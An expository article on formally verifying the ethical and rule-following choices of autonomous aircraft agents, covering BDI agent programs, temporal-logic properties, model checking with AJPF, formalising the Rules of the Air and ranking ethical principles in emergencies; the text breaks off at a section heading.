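# Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems

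## What is proved when an ethical choice is verified?

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a requirement written in logic. Machine ethics is the study of how a computer can take right and wrong into account when choosing what to do. Researchers who combine the two fields write ethical principles into the software that picks the actions of a drone, car or robot, rank those principles by how serious it is to violate each, and try to prove that the software's choices respect the ranking. Most of the founding work comes from groups in Liverpool, Manchester and Bristol.

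An unmanned aircraft that runs low on fuel and has to land at once may have to choose between a field where people are standing and an empty public road. Its maker wants to show a regulator that it will never choose the field while the road is available. Test flights help, but they cover only the situations that somebody thought to stage. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, built a prototype for such emergencies. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) then showed how to prove that such a program chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". Nearly every word in that phrase has a technical meaning, and those meanings determine how much the maker can promise the regulator.

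### The agent and the autopilot

The method needs a machine built in layers, and *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes three. The bottom layer is the hardware. The middle layer is conventional control software, such as an autopilot, which can fly to a destination but does not choose one. The top layer is a separate program that makes the choices and steps in again only when a fault, a surprise or a new destination comes up. Engineers use formal proof only for the top layer. They test the hardware in real conditions, and they analyse the control software mathematically and try it in simulation.

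The split makes the proof feasible. An aircraft can have infinitely many positions and speeds, but the top program has few choices open to it because it rarely handles raw sensor values. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a nuclear inspection robot that has to stop when an obstacle comes within 5 cm. Ordinary Java code reads the laser scanner, takes the smallest distance and, if it is below a threshold, passes only the fact `too_close` to the program that decides to stop.

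The older alternative is to model decisions and physics together as one hybrid automaton, a machine whose discrete states each contain equations for continuous change. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues argue in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) that this scales badly when the decisions involve much reasoning, because the reasoning has to be modelled as a chain of extra states that all contain the same physics.

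In this line of work, the top program is a BDI agent, which makes decisions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are the information it holds about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. These psychological terms refer here to data structures. For example, "the agent believes the road is clear" means that the formula `clear(road)` is in the program's store of beliefs or follows from it.

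A programmer gives the agent a library of plans, each with the form *trigger : guard ← body*. In the notation of Gwendolen, the BDI language behind most of the Liverpool and Manchester proofs, a much simplified plan for the aircraft might read:

```
+!land : { ~B clear(road) } ← enactRoute(field);
```

The trigger, `+!land`, occurs when the agent acquires a goal to land. The guard, in braces, is satisfied when the agent does not believe that the road is clear. In the body, the agent instructs the autopilot to follow the route to the field with the people in it. A second plan, with the opposite guard, would send the aircraft to the road.

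The `~` in the guard means that the agent does not believe something, which, as Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) note in *Model checking agent programming languages*, differs from believing that it is false. If the camera never looked at the road, the agent does not believe the road is clear, so the guard is satisfied and the aircraft heads for the people. If the programmer had instead required a belief that the road was blocked, neither plan would apply and the agent would have nothing to do. Neither version is obviously right, and the choice between them is already partly an ethical one.

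### Writing the requirement in logic

The requirement has to be stated as precisely as the program, usually in linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula describes a single execution, treated as an infinite sequence of states. The two best-known operators are □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"), so □¬bad means that nothing bad ever happens, and ◇good means that something good happens at some point. A program satisfies a formula if every one of its executions does.

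To this the Liverpool group added operators for the inside of an agent. **B** *f* is true in a state exactly when *f* follows from the agent's beliefs in that state. **A** *f* is true when *f* was the last action to change the environment, and there are similar operators for goals, intentions and perceptions. One early example concerns a robot that searches rubble for earthquake survivors:

□(**B** can_leave → (**B** found ∨ **B** area_empty))

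Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The aircraft maker's requirement comes out in the same style:

□(**A** enactRoute(field) → ¬**B** clear(road))

The property to be proved is that whenever the aircraft is flying to the field, the agent does not believe the road is clear. The formula deliberately refers to the agent's belief about the road, not the road's actual state. Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can write a perfect model of the world, so a proof about real outcomes would always depend on a doubtful model, but that it is feasible to prove the agent never knowingly picks the worse option.

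Small differences in such formulas change what a proof establishes. *Practical Verification* replaces □¬bad with □**B**¬bad and glosses the new formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Read strictly, the gloss fits a weaker formula, □¬**B** bad, which an agent satisfies even if it has no belief about whether something bad is happening. Such an agent fails the stronger formula. Dennis, Fisher and Webster point out in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* that the language of these formulas also allows no temporal operator inside a belief, so a requirement about what the agent believes *will* happen to the road cannot be translated directly.

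Other researchers put the ethics into the logic. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes Priya and Rao's deontic temporal logic, which adds operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. They use the logic to specify properties such as fairness. In the Liverpool approach, the ethical ranking is part of the agent, and the formulas refer only to what the agent believes, wants and does.

### Searching every execution

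Model checking automatically searches every possible execution of a finite model or program for a violation of a property. A toy model of the aircraft needs five states.

| State | What holds there | Next |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | The fuel alarm sounds | s1 or s2 |
| s1 | Goal to land; the agent believes the road clear | s3 |
| s2 | Goal to land; the agent has no such belief | s4 |
| s3 | Flying to the road; the agent believes it clear | s3 |
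| s4 | Flying to the field; no belief that the road is clear | s4 |

The last two states, s3 and s4, lead back to themselves because LTL executions never end. The only two executions are s0 s1 s3 s3… and s0 s2 s4 s4…, so a reader can check both by hand.

A model checker tries to refute a property. It negates the formula, turns the negation into a small automaton that accepts exactly the executions that violate the property, and steps through the model and the automaton together. An execution violates the maker's requirement if the aircraft at some point flies to the field while the agent believes the road is clear. Neither execution does this, so the property holds. If the maker had instead required □¬**A** enactRoute(field), that the aircraft never flies to the field, the checker would return s0, s2, s4 as a counterexample. The program may still be acceptable, but the maker would know that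 it can send the aircraft towards the people, though never while the agent believes the road is clear.

Whoever drew this table assumed that the camera looks only once. If a report of a clear road arrives after the aircraft has turned toward the field, there is a sixth state, in which the agent's last action was to fly to the field and it believes the road is clear. The requirement held in the first five states but fails in this one. Perhaps the agent should change course, or perhaps the formula should apply only at the moment of choice. The five-state model leaves out the case that raises this question.

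Program model checking needs no hand-built model of the agent, because it runs the agent's actual code through all its executions. Most of these studies use Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), an extension of the Java program checker Java PathFinder. Java PathFinder runs programs on a special virtual machine that records every point where an execution could have gone differently, then backtracks to try the other branch. Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program written with a toolkit called the Agent Infrastructure Layer, so AJPF can run a Gwendolen agent on that machine and look up its beliefs and goals as it runs. The toolkit, AJPF and several agent languages make up the MCAPL (Model Checking Agent Programming Languages) framework.

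The agent receives information about the outside world as perceptions, and the researchers first work out from the program which ones could affect it. They then write a stand-in environment that delivers or withholds each of these perceptions at random. AJPF follows both branches of every random choice, so the check covers every combination, including ones that would be bizarre in practice. This is thorough but takes a lot of computation, since ten yes-or-no perceptions already give 1,024 combinations each time the agent checks its surroundings.

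Verification catches real mistakes. Fisher and colleagues tried to prove that a satellite's agent would always, under suitable conditions, get back onto its path. The attempt failed, partly because an order to move elsewhere, if it arrived during the manoeuvre, could leave the satellite trying to go to two places at once.

Checking the program itself instead of a model of it has an obvious appeal for a regulator. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, stress that AJPF checks the code the agent will run, and does so before operation, so the check does not slow the agent down. But AJPF itself is slow. Fisher and Dennis's tutorial slides, *Verifiable Autonomy*, put typical runs at minutes or hours, against seconds for conventional checkers such as Spin, and *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* mentions days in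 extreme cases. That paper offers a partial remedy, which is to have AJPF generate a model from the code once and hand it to another checker. Generating the model is still slow, but Spin can then test many properties on it, and PRISM, a probabilistic checker, can calculate, for example, how likely a robot is to drop a table leg while passing it to a person.

In theorem proving, the engineer describes the system by a logical formula *S*, states the requirement as *R*, and derives *S* ⇒ *R* by rules of inference. Such a proof can cover infinitely many states, which an exhaustive search cannot, but it usually requires an expert and can be only partly automated. The two methods work well together. Benjumea and colleagues check their stopping agent with AJPF and use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, for the code that connects the agent to the rest of the robot. For the robot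 as a whole, they rely on simulation and laboratory tests.

### The form of the guarantee

Every result of this kind shows that a given program satisfies a given formula in a given modelled environment. The program, the model of the environment and the formula each limit what the system's maker can claim.

The proof covers the agent program, but not the aircraft's autopilot, its camera or the software that turns images into beliefs. It also depends on the model checker being correct. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that there is much less assurance for AJPF's own LTL algorithm than for Spin's, which has been used for decades, and they give this as a further reason to export models.

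The environment deliberately includes every combination of the listed perceptions, even unrealistic ones, so a property verified in it also holds in any real situation made up of those perceptions. The proof does not cover perceptions that nobody listed. Some inputs also contain judgements made before they reach the agent. In the emergency prototype, a separate planner supplies the plans and labels each with the principles it risks violating, and Dennis and colleagues used hard-coded stand-ins for that planner. The proof still holds even if a label fails to mention the people in a field and the agent chooses that field as a result.

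Researchers can prove a stronger conclusion by adding an explicit assumption. Suppose the rescue robot's sensors detect every survivor and its motors carry out every command. Then the property about the robot's beliefs becomes one about the world, namely that the robot finds the person or the area is empty. Somebody has to justify the assumption by other means, but a regulator can see it and dispute it. In a detailed simulation, the same assumption might be hidden in the code.

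The proof establishes only the formula, and paraphrases tend to lose parts of it. *Formal Raising* summarises the Liverpool result as proof that an agent selects the most ethical plan available under a specified policy. The summary rightly mentions the policy but omits the original abstract's phrase "to the best of its beliefs". The aircraft's maker needs both qualifications. It can honestly tell the regulator that the agent will never choose the field with the people while the agent believes a less grave option is open, where the maker's own ranking decides what counts as less grave.

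### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its requirement, and validation checks that the requirement, including any ethical ranking it contains, is the right one. A drone that ranked property above people could pass verification if its requirement specified that ranking. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) quotes the software engineer Boehm's version of the distinction: "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation.

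Model checking can still help with validation. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, distinguish two kinds of property they had been proving. One kind shows that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, typically that it always picks the least bad option according to that theory. The other shows that the program gives the expected answer in a situation where people already agree on it. For the low-fuel aircraft, they listed four landing sites (a field with power lines, a field with people, a public road and an empty field) and used the model checker to test every combination. One property they confirmed was that the aircraft lands on the road only when no empty field is available. Because the expected answer comes from human judgement about the case and not from the policy, a failure could reveal a bad ranking as well as a bug.

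Like ordinary testing, this second kind of check is only as good as its list of situations. Dennis and Fisher still think it necessary, because asking the people affected to approve the rules is not enough. The rules in their own smart-home program looked sensible but would not evacuate the house in a fire.

All of this requires a policy that can be inspected. When a programmer has written the principles and their order as symbols, a formula can refer to them, and a checker can examine each of the finitely many options the agent has at any moment. A system that has learned its behaviour from data has neither symbolic principles nor a finite set of options to check. Dennis and Fisher note that proofs about such systems yield probabilities and rest on strong assumptions about probability, and that full verification may not be possible yet, which leaves testing. They are more hopeful about hybrids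 that learn rules or a ranking and then store them explicitly, since existing tools could check the stored version.

Explicit rules also have drawbacks. Somebody has to write them, and Luckcuck concedes that some problems cannot be stated as rules. The standard example is recognising what a camera sees. He advises keeping learned components for such tasks and giving the high-level decisions to a symbolic agent. An aircraft designed this way would have a verifiable policy about where to land and would use a neural network to judge whether the road was clear.

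## How are the Rules of the Air turned into provable properties?

An aircraft has to obey existing rules before anyone ranks ethical principles for it. In Britain these are the Rules of the Air, about 15,000 words on who gives way to whom, how low an aircraft may fly and when it may start to taxi. They suit researchers who want to prove properties of a decision-making program, because the policy already exists. The researchers must still translate the rules into logic, which changes them more than is apparent from the finished formulas.

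### The pilot nobody has to certify

The maker of a conventional aircraft has to show the regulator that the airframe and its systems are safe. The regulator assumes that a qualified crew will fly the aircraft, so the maker does not have to provide evidence about the pilot. *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) pointed out that this assumption fails when software replaces the pilot. The maker then has to provide evidence about the software's decisions as well.

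Pilots work under written rules and must show that they can apply them before they get a licence, so their behaviour can be analysed in a way that human behaviour in general cannot. The researchers therefore proposed proving that the program's choices conform to the same rules. They offered this proof as one piece of evidence for a regulator, not as sufficient grounds for approval.

### Three rules and a planted bug

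They began with three rules. Two aircraft that meet head-on must each turn right if there is a danger of collision. An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. No aircraft may taxi without permission. They chose the first two rules partly because those rules can conflict, for example when another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome.

The model for the Spin checker had four parts: an "Executive" that makes the decisions, a sensor unit, a navigation manager and air traffic control. It contained no airspace. The sensor unit and the navigation manager simply sent alerts at arbitrary moments, and Spin tried every possibility. The head-on rule became

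□(objectIsApproaching → direction = Right)

and the aerodrome rule became

□((changeHeading ∧ nearAerodrome ∧ ¬objectIsApproaching ∧ ¬toldOtherwise) → direction ≠ Right)

The researchers added the condition ¬objectIsApproaching, which does not appear in the rule as they quote it, and so settled the conflict in favour of avoiding the other aircraft. The single term toldOtherwise covers several things, including ground signals, the pattern of traffic and a controller's instructions.

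Spin confirmed all three properties in milliseconds. The researchers then rewrote the Executive as a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans and checked it with the much slower AJPF. The formulas now referred to beliefs, so the head-on rule became □(**B** objectIsApproaching → **B** direction(right)). To see whether the method would catch an ordinary programming mistake, they removed avoidance's priority over navigation. The faulty agent started turning right to avoid the other aircraft and then turned left to follow the aerodrome rule, and AJPF reported the violation.

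These checks assumed perfect sensors. *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a longer report by Webster, Fisher and colleagues from the same year, used the probabilistic checker PRISM to model a sensor that detects 95% of head-on approaches. The probability that the aircraft complied was only 87%, because the formula holds for a run only if the aircraft responds correctly to every approach in it.

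### What the 23 properties cover

By 2014 the group had a fuller agent, which flew a simulated aircraft from parking stand to parking stand and regularly polled seven subsystems, among them the fuel gauge, the route planner and the radio link to air traffic control. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, list 23 properties for it. Eight come from the Rules of the Air. The other 15 come from interviews with experts about airmanship, meaning what a competent pilot does even where no rule mentions it. Four of the 23, slightly simplified, look like this:

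| Requirement | Property |
|---|---|
| Turn right when an aircraft approaches head-on and there is a danger of collision | □(**B** intruderAircraft → ◇**B** flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)) |
| Do not taxi without permission | □(**B** taxying → **B** taxiClearanceGiven) |
| Pay attention to air traffic control (airmanship) | □◇**B** polled(atc) |
| Check the fuel before starting to cruise (airmanship) | □(**A** send(planner, enactRoute, cruise) → **B** fuel(cruise, level)) |

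Unlike the 2011 version of the head-on rule, this one does not contain the word "right". It only requires the agent to enter its emergency-avoidance phase. A separate planner then plans the route, which Webster and colleagues assume goes to the right and around the other aircraft. The operator ◇ also sets no deadline, so an agent that reacted a minute late would still satisfy the formula. The researchers use the same formula for two other rules, the commander's duty to take all possible measures against collision and the ban on flying dangerously close to other aircraft. They argue that entering the avoidance phase is all this agent can do about a collision. That may be right for this design, but it means that the "23 properties" are not 23 different formulas.

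The property about air traffic control is also weaker than its English version. The operators □◇ mean that something keeps happening for ever, so the proof shows that the agent never stops requesting messages from the radio link, but not that it obeys them.

In one case the formula is stricter than the rule. The rule forbids an aircraft that cannot reach its destination by radio from setting off for certain aerodromes if poor visibility or low cloud is forecast on arrival. The formula requires an agent that is on its stand and believes these conditions hold to stay there *always*. Taken literally, this means it could not leave even after the weather had cleared. The added restriction is cautious, but a regulator who saw only the English requirement would not know it existed.

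### Sensor reports or positions

In most of these checks, the environment consists only of the reports the agent might receive. Webster and colleagues call this an implicit environment. It includes the message that an aircraft is approaching but doesn't model the aircraft or its distance, so checking a rule that specifies a distance in feet requires something more.

In 2012 Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, built an explicit environment, with headings, speeds, latitudes and longitudes. Another aircraft flies straight at the unmanned one and never gives way. At 20,000 feet a sensor detects it and the agent begins to avoid it by turning right. When the intruder is out of range again, the agent turns back towards its route. The property to prove was

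□¬**B** separationUnsafe

The environment tracks the positions of both aircraft and gives the agent the belief separationUnsafe if they come within 500 feet of each other. A formula about this belief establishes something about distance only because the environment never fails to supply the belief when the aircraft are that close.

The 500-foot figure comes from a rule about low flying, which forbids an aircraft to come closer than that to any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. The Rules set no minimum distance between aircraft and only forbid flying so close as to create a danger of collision. The 2014 paper acknowledges that it assumes 500 feet is a safe distance and applies the low-flying figure to the whole flight.

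With the sensor range fixed, the model had only one execution, and the researchers concede that checking it looks much like running a test. They therefore varied the range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the property held in all 1,001 cases. The aircraft passed 944 feet apart at the shortest range and 1,129 feet apart at the longest.

The researchers had based this environment on a recording of the same encounter in a detailed flight simulator. The two aircraft passed 820 feet apart in the simulator, but 1,129 feet apart in the model. The model had the aircraft change heading instantly, while in the simulator it turned at 0.83 degrees per second. When the researchers added that turn rate, the model gave 929 feet, and the property still held for every sensor range. The remaining 109-foot gap may come from the time the aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which the model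 still left out.

The original proof was valid for its model, but the model overestimated the separation by more than 300 feet, and nothing in the proof would have revealed this. The conclusion still held because the actual separation was well above the limit. As a rough check, cutting the sensor range reduced the separation in the first model by 185 feet. The same reduction for the simulated aircraft would leave a separation of about 635 feet, still above the limit.

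An explicit environment also covers fewer cases. When the environment consists only of sensor reports, the checker tries every combination of them, but when it contains real trajectories, the checker tries only those the modeller included. If none is head-on, the checker never examines the agent's response to a head-on approach. The 500-foot result covers one intruder, approaching from one direction at constant height. Webster and colleagues suggest using several environments with different amounts of detail and varying the intruder's starting point, speed and heading, although the checks would then take longer.

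### The fuel reading that stayed

Most of the properties held when the researchers first checked this agent, but some failed. One of the failures concerned fuel. The agent stores each fuel reading as a belief and should delete it after use:

□(**B** fuel(level, *l*, *n*) → ◇¬**B** fuel(level, *l*, *n*))

Here *l* is the amount of fuel and *n* is the message number. If an old reading stayed in the store, the agent could hold two fuel levels at once and approve a route that needed more fuel than it had.

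AJPF reported a violation in less than six minutes. The researchers ran it again in a mode that prints the agent's beliefs at every step. In the state that violated the property, the aircraft had landed and parked at Sumburgh airport, but the agent still believed it had 200 litres of fuel. They first suspected the landing plans, but those deleted their reading correctly. They then went through the rest of the code and found that the agent received a fuel reading in three places but deleted one in only two. The missing deletion belonged at the start of the mission, where the agent plans its taxi to the runway. They added that one instruction and repeated the check, which took nearly two hours and found no error.

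Model checking found this bug, which no simulated flight had exposed because the test aircraft always had plenty of fuel. Simulation had found an unrealistic turn that the model checker could not detect.

### Words without thresholds

The proofs cover a small part of the Rules. Webster and colleagues left out many rules that are imprecise or that depend on notions such as likelihood, expectation and the other pilot's intention. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), a later commentary on this work, considers it impractical to formalise all of the Rules. Liu's 2012 master's thesis at Liverpool put sixty of the rules into temporal logic, but it focused on writing the formulas rather than verifying an aircraft against them.

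Some of the difficulty lies in expressing time. After landing, an aircraft has to clear the landing area "as soon as it is possible to do so". The operator ◇ is too weak because it allows any delay. A logic with time limits could express a requirement to clear the area within a given number of seconds, but somebody would have to choose the number.

"Danger of collision" poses the same problem in space. *Interpretation and Formalization of the Right-of-Way Rules*, written for NASA by Carreño, Moscato and colleagues in 2022, formalizes the equivalent American rules. These distinguish aircraft that are "converging", where the one on the other's right has priority, from aircraft that meet "head-on, or nearly so", where both turn right. The paper models each aircraft as a position and a velocity on a flat plane. Two aircraft converge if each is ahead of the other and their projected paths bring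 them closer than some distance δ. They meet head-on if their directions also differ by 180 degrees, within a tolerance θ. The user of the definitions has to choose δ and θ.

Carreño and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that two aircraft never both have the right of way. The result holds for all positions, all non-zero velocities and all values of δ and θ, so it does not help in choosing δ and θ. It also allows encounters in which neither aircraft has priority, for instance after one has crossed the other's path.

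An earlier formalisation of the same rules classified two aircraft as converging whenever the distance between them was shrinking, even if they would pass a thousand nautical miles apart, and as head-on only if they were perfectly aligned. These definitions were mathematically sound but did not match how air traffic controllers use the words. Carreño and colleagues found the mismatch by asking aviation experts, which is validation in the sense of the previous section.

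Mariners have a similar rulebook. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses formal versions of the head-on, crossing and overtaking rules, written in signal temporal logic, which is related to LTL but handles measured quantities and time limits. Each kind of encounter includes an explicit condition that a collision is possible, and the encounter counts only if it persists for a set time, so danger can be checked using geometry and elapsed time.

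Airmanship is also hard to formalise because it includes knowing when not to follow a rule. Webster and colleagues noticed that a rule of the form "in situation A do B" usually carries an unwritten "unless B looks dangerous". Suppose an aircraft approaches head-on and drops its left wing, a sign that it is about to turn left. Turning right, as the rule requires, would then make a collision more likely. The 2011 agent could take this into account, so the researchers replaced the single head-on property with three, which covered an approaching aircraft that intends to turn right, one that intends to turn left and one whose intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all three. But the researchers had to think of the exception first and assume that a sensor could recognise the other aircraft's intention. An aircraft that breaks a rule to spare people on the ground also needs a ranking of harms.

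### Dubot's rules of conduct

In *Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace*, Thomas Dubot of the French aerospace research centre ONERA tried to write down the principles behind the regulations. He drew on the Rules of the Air, the performance goals of the International Civil Aviation Organization and proposed laws for robots, including Isaac Asimov's fictional ones. His eight rules require the aircraft to avoid injuring people, obey authorised personnel, protect itself and other property, behave predictably, respect priority and emergency procedures, identify itself truthfully, avoid degrading the traffic system and keep a record of everything it does. Several of the rules explicitly yield to those above them.

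Dubot immediately found conflicts. An operator may order the aircraft onto a course that its sensors show is dangerous. An aircraft with the right of way should hold its course, but it may have to swerve if the other aircraft refuses to yield, and pilots who know this could learn not to yield. A cheap drone might have to crash on purpose to keep others safe.

He answered that safety always comes first in aviation and cannot be traded off. He then proposed a simpler set of three laws that ranked obedience first, safety second and predictability third, because he thought the public would more readily accept autonomous flight if a human command could override everything else. The aviation documents don't require that reversal. A model checker could verify an aircraft against either ranking, but the two aircraft would respond differently to a dangerous command from an operator.

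Dubot planned to formalise the rules in answer set programming, a language suited to rules with exceptions, but did not do so in the paper. *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2022) uses it to encode a safety code for model aircraft. The duty to yield to aircraft with people on board translates fairly directly, but the ban on careless or reckless flying becomes a check for earlier violations, which a reckless first-time flyer would pass.

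### Right of way between drones

Much drone traffic has no settled rule to translate into a provable property. According to ASSURE's *Right-of-way Rules (A54_A11L.UAS.97)*, small drones in the United States must give way to every other aircraft, even one that overtakes them. Standards for other drones follow the general rule that the overtaking aircraft gives way, so the same encounter can require opposite responses depending on the category of drone. Rules for encounters between two unmanned aircraft, or for swarms, have yet to be developed, according to Embry-Riddle, a university studying the question for the Federal Aviation Administration. The broader American rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, with a deadline that month, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

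Researchers also devise their own conventions. *Developing Fundamental Diagrams for Urban Air Mobility Traffic Based on Physical Experiments* (2025) notes that the sky has no fixed junctions, so drones cannot take turns in order of arrival. For simplicity, its drones yield according to their index numbers. *Model Predictive Supervisory Control for Hierarchical and Distributed UAS Traffic Management* (2026) divides the airspace into corridors, where a drone acquires the right to move along a segment and later releases it. Right of way then depends on which drone holds which segment, rather than on angles and distances. Finite automata can represent this, although the number of automata grows with the map.

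Other work does not require a yes-or-no proof, or does not start from a written rule. *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) describes ProMis, a system that estimates how well a mission complies with local regulations when maps and sensor data are uncertain. *World2Rules* (2026) learns its rules from reports of past violations. From 300 of these reports it produced 15 short logical rules for runways, such as that there is a collision risk if one aircraft crosses a runway while another is landing on it. Anyone can read and dispute these rules, and a checker could in principle use them. But they summarise reported incidents, so they would not cover a new kind of conflict between drones.

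## How does an aircraft choose the least bad option in an emergency?

Regulators assume that a human pilot will break the Rules of the Air if lives depend on it. Software will not do so unless it is designed to, so its designers have to decide when it may break the Rules and how it should then choose between its options. Dennis and colleagues wrote their 2013 prototype for handling emergencies in Ethan, a language that extends Gwendolen. They developed three emergency scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot: a shortage of fuel, another aircraft that will not get out of the way, and a brake failure on the runway.

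### When the lawful plans run out

Dennis and colleagues assume that engineers have already verified an Ethan agent's ordinary plans against the Rules of the Air, and they treat these plans as ethical by default. The agent compares options ethically only if no ordinary plan fits the situation, or if it has tried every plan that fits and still not reached its goal.

To recognise the second case, Ethan records each plan the agent uses for a goal and prevents its reuse for that goal. When no plan remains, the agent sends a separate planner the goal and the ethical principles relevant at that moment. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the principles it risks violating. The agent tries the most ethical plan first, then the next if that fails.

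The planner never receives the agent's ranking of the principles. The researchers considered sending it the ranking and having it return only the best plan, but they preferred to keep the ranking private. Their design also keeps the choice of plan inside the program that the model checker examines.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes an earlier design, the "ethical governor" that Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech built for autonomous weapons. The governor checked each proposed use of lethal force and vetoed any that broke a prohibition. A veto works if the machine can safely do nothing, but an aircraft that is out of fuel has to come down. Ethan therefore lets the agent violate a principle when it has no plan left that is more ethical.

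### From ranked principles to ranked plans

Dennis and Fisher repeat the 2016 article's formal definition of an ethical principle, in which E*φ* means "the agent considers it unethical to allow or cause ¬*φ*". This definition does not distinguish between hitting somebody and failing to prevent the collision.

An ethical policy is a set of such principles ranked by how grave it is to violate them. The ranking must be total, which means that for any two principles, either one is graver to violate or both are equally grave. In the 2013 version, each principle's rank is a whole number, and a higher number means a graver violation.

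General principles are too vague for a planner to apply. For example, moving ten metres to the left may injure somebody on the ground but is probably harmless in the air. Dennis and colleagues therefore write a separate concrete policy for each context. In their prototype, a context is a phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing. An entry E(*c*, *φ*, *i*) means that in context *c* the outcome *φ* breaches a principle, with rank *i*.

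To compare two plans, the agent counts the principles that each would violate at the highest rank and prefers the plan with fewer violations. If the counts are equal, it moves down one rank and counts again. One extra violation at a higher rank therefore outweighs any number of violations at lower ranks. If the counts are equal at every rank, the plans are equally ethical.

The definition printed in 2013 needs two corrections to express this. In it, S1 and S2 are the two plans' sets of violations, and the first clause applies if a violation in S2 is graver than every violation in S2. No violation is graver than itself, so the clause could never apply, and the second S2 must be meant as S1. The next clause requires "exactly one" matching violation at each graver rank, but the intended meaning requires the same number in both sets.

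Dennis's slides on the 2016 work, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, state the order in words without the slip. One plan is worse than another if the worst violation it does not share with the other is graver. If those violations are equally bad, the plan that violates more principles is worse. Taken literally, this can give a different answer from counting rank by rank when several principles share a rank. Suppose one plan violates principles of ranks 4, 1 and 1, and another violates different principles of ranks 4 and 2. Counted rank by rank, the first plan is better because it has no violation at rank 2. Counted by total violations, the second is better because it has two rather than three. The emergencies below contain no such case, but a maker would have to settle the wording before asking anyone to prove that a program follows it.

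All the principles apply at once. Dennis and colleagues contrast this with contrary-to-duty obligations in the logic of duties, where a lower-ranked duty applies only after the agent has violated a higher one. In Ethan, a plan's minor violations count from the start, and they can determine the choice when every remaining plan involves the same major violation.

### Low on fuel

In the fuel scenario, the agent receives a low-fuel alert and tries to land. If it finds no safe site, it calls the planner, which offers three options.

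| Landing site | Principles at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), collision with objects on the ground (3), the 500-foot low-flying rule (2), damage to own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | Collision with people (5), the 500-foot rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), the 500-foot rule (2) |

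The agent rules out the field with people because it is the only site with a rank 5 violation. The other two sites tie at rank 4, with one violation each. At rank 3, the field with power lines has one violation and the road has none, so the agent lands on the road.

Most of the ranking is unnecessary here. Every principle that the road puts at risk is also at risk in the field with power lines, so the road would be a better choice than that field under any ranking. The policy only has to treat a collision with people as worse than damage to infrastructure, which few people would dispute.

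Other parts of the policy are more open to dispute. Dennis and colleagues also give a general ranking, in which harm to people is the most serious, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The fuel policy reverses the last two, treating damage to the aircraft as the least serious outcome and damage to infrastructure as among the most serious. That may well be sensible for an unmanned aircraft about to crash, but it contradicts the general ranking rather than adding detail to it. A proof that the agent follows the fuel policy would not reveal this contradiction.

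Dennis explains that the researchers varied different things in different proofs about the aircraft. In one, the plans were anonymous and the checker tried every combination of violated principles, so the proof covers any labels the planner might attach, as long as they come from the listed principles. In another, they fixed the landing sites, varied which ones were available, and showed that the aircraft lands on the road only when it has no empty field. In the intruder proof, they fixed the plans and labels and varied whether each plan worked.

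### An intruder that will not give way

The unmanned aircraft is cruising when its sensor reports another aircraft approaching head-on. The agent enters its emergency-avoidance phase, requests a route to the right as the Rules require, follows it and waits for a set time. Normally the report would then disappear. In this scenario, the other pilot, who may be malicious or badly trained, does not take the expected evasive action, and the sensor still reports a collision course.

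The agent's only ordinary plans are to turn right, and it has already done so. It calls the planner, which returns these options:

| Plan | Principles at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | *φ*1, the turn-right rule (2) |
| Return to base | *φ*4, collision with an aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | *φ*2, the 500-foot rule (2); *φ*3, collision with objects on the ground (3); *φ*4, collision with an aircraft (4) |

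The agent turns left, breaking the turn-right rule only after obeying it has failed. The intruder matches this turn as well, which leaves two plans, landing and returning to base. They are equal at rank 4, but landing also has a violation at rank 3, so the agent returns to base, which works. The agent can choose only by the plans' labels, and here they were a poor guide, because the plan without a collision label failed to end the danger and a plan with one succeeded.

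Ordinary plans carry no labels, so the agent has nothing to weigh against one while it is available. If the other aircraft dropped its left wing and the ordinary plans did not cover that exception, Ethan's agent would still turn right, wait, and only then consider a left turn, when the two aircraft would be closer together. This design justifies breaking a rule only after the rule has failed, even if the agent could have predicted the failure.

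### Four properties of the intruder case

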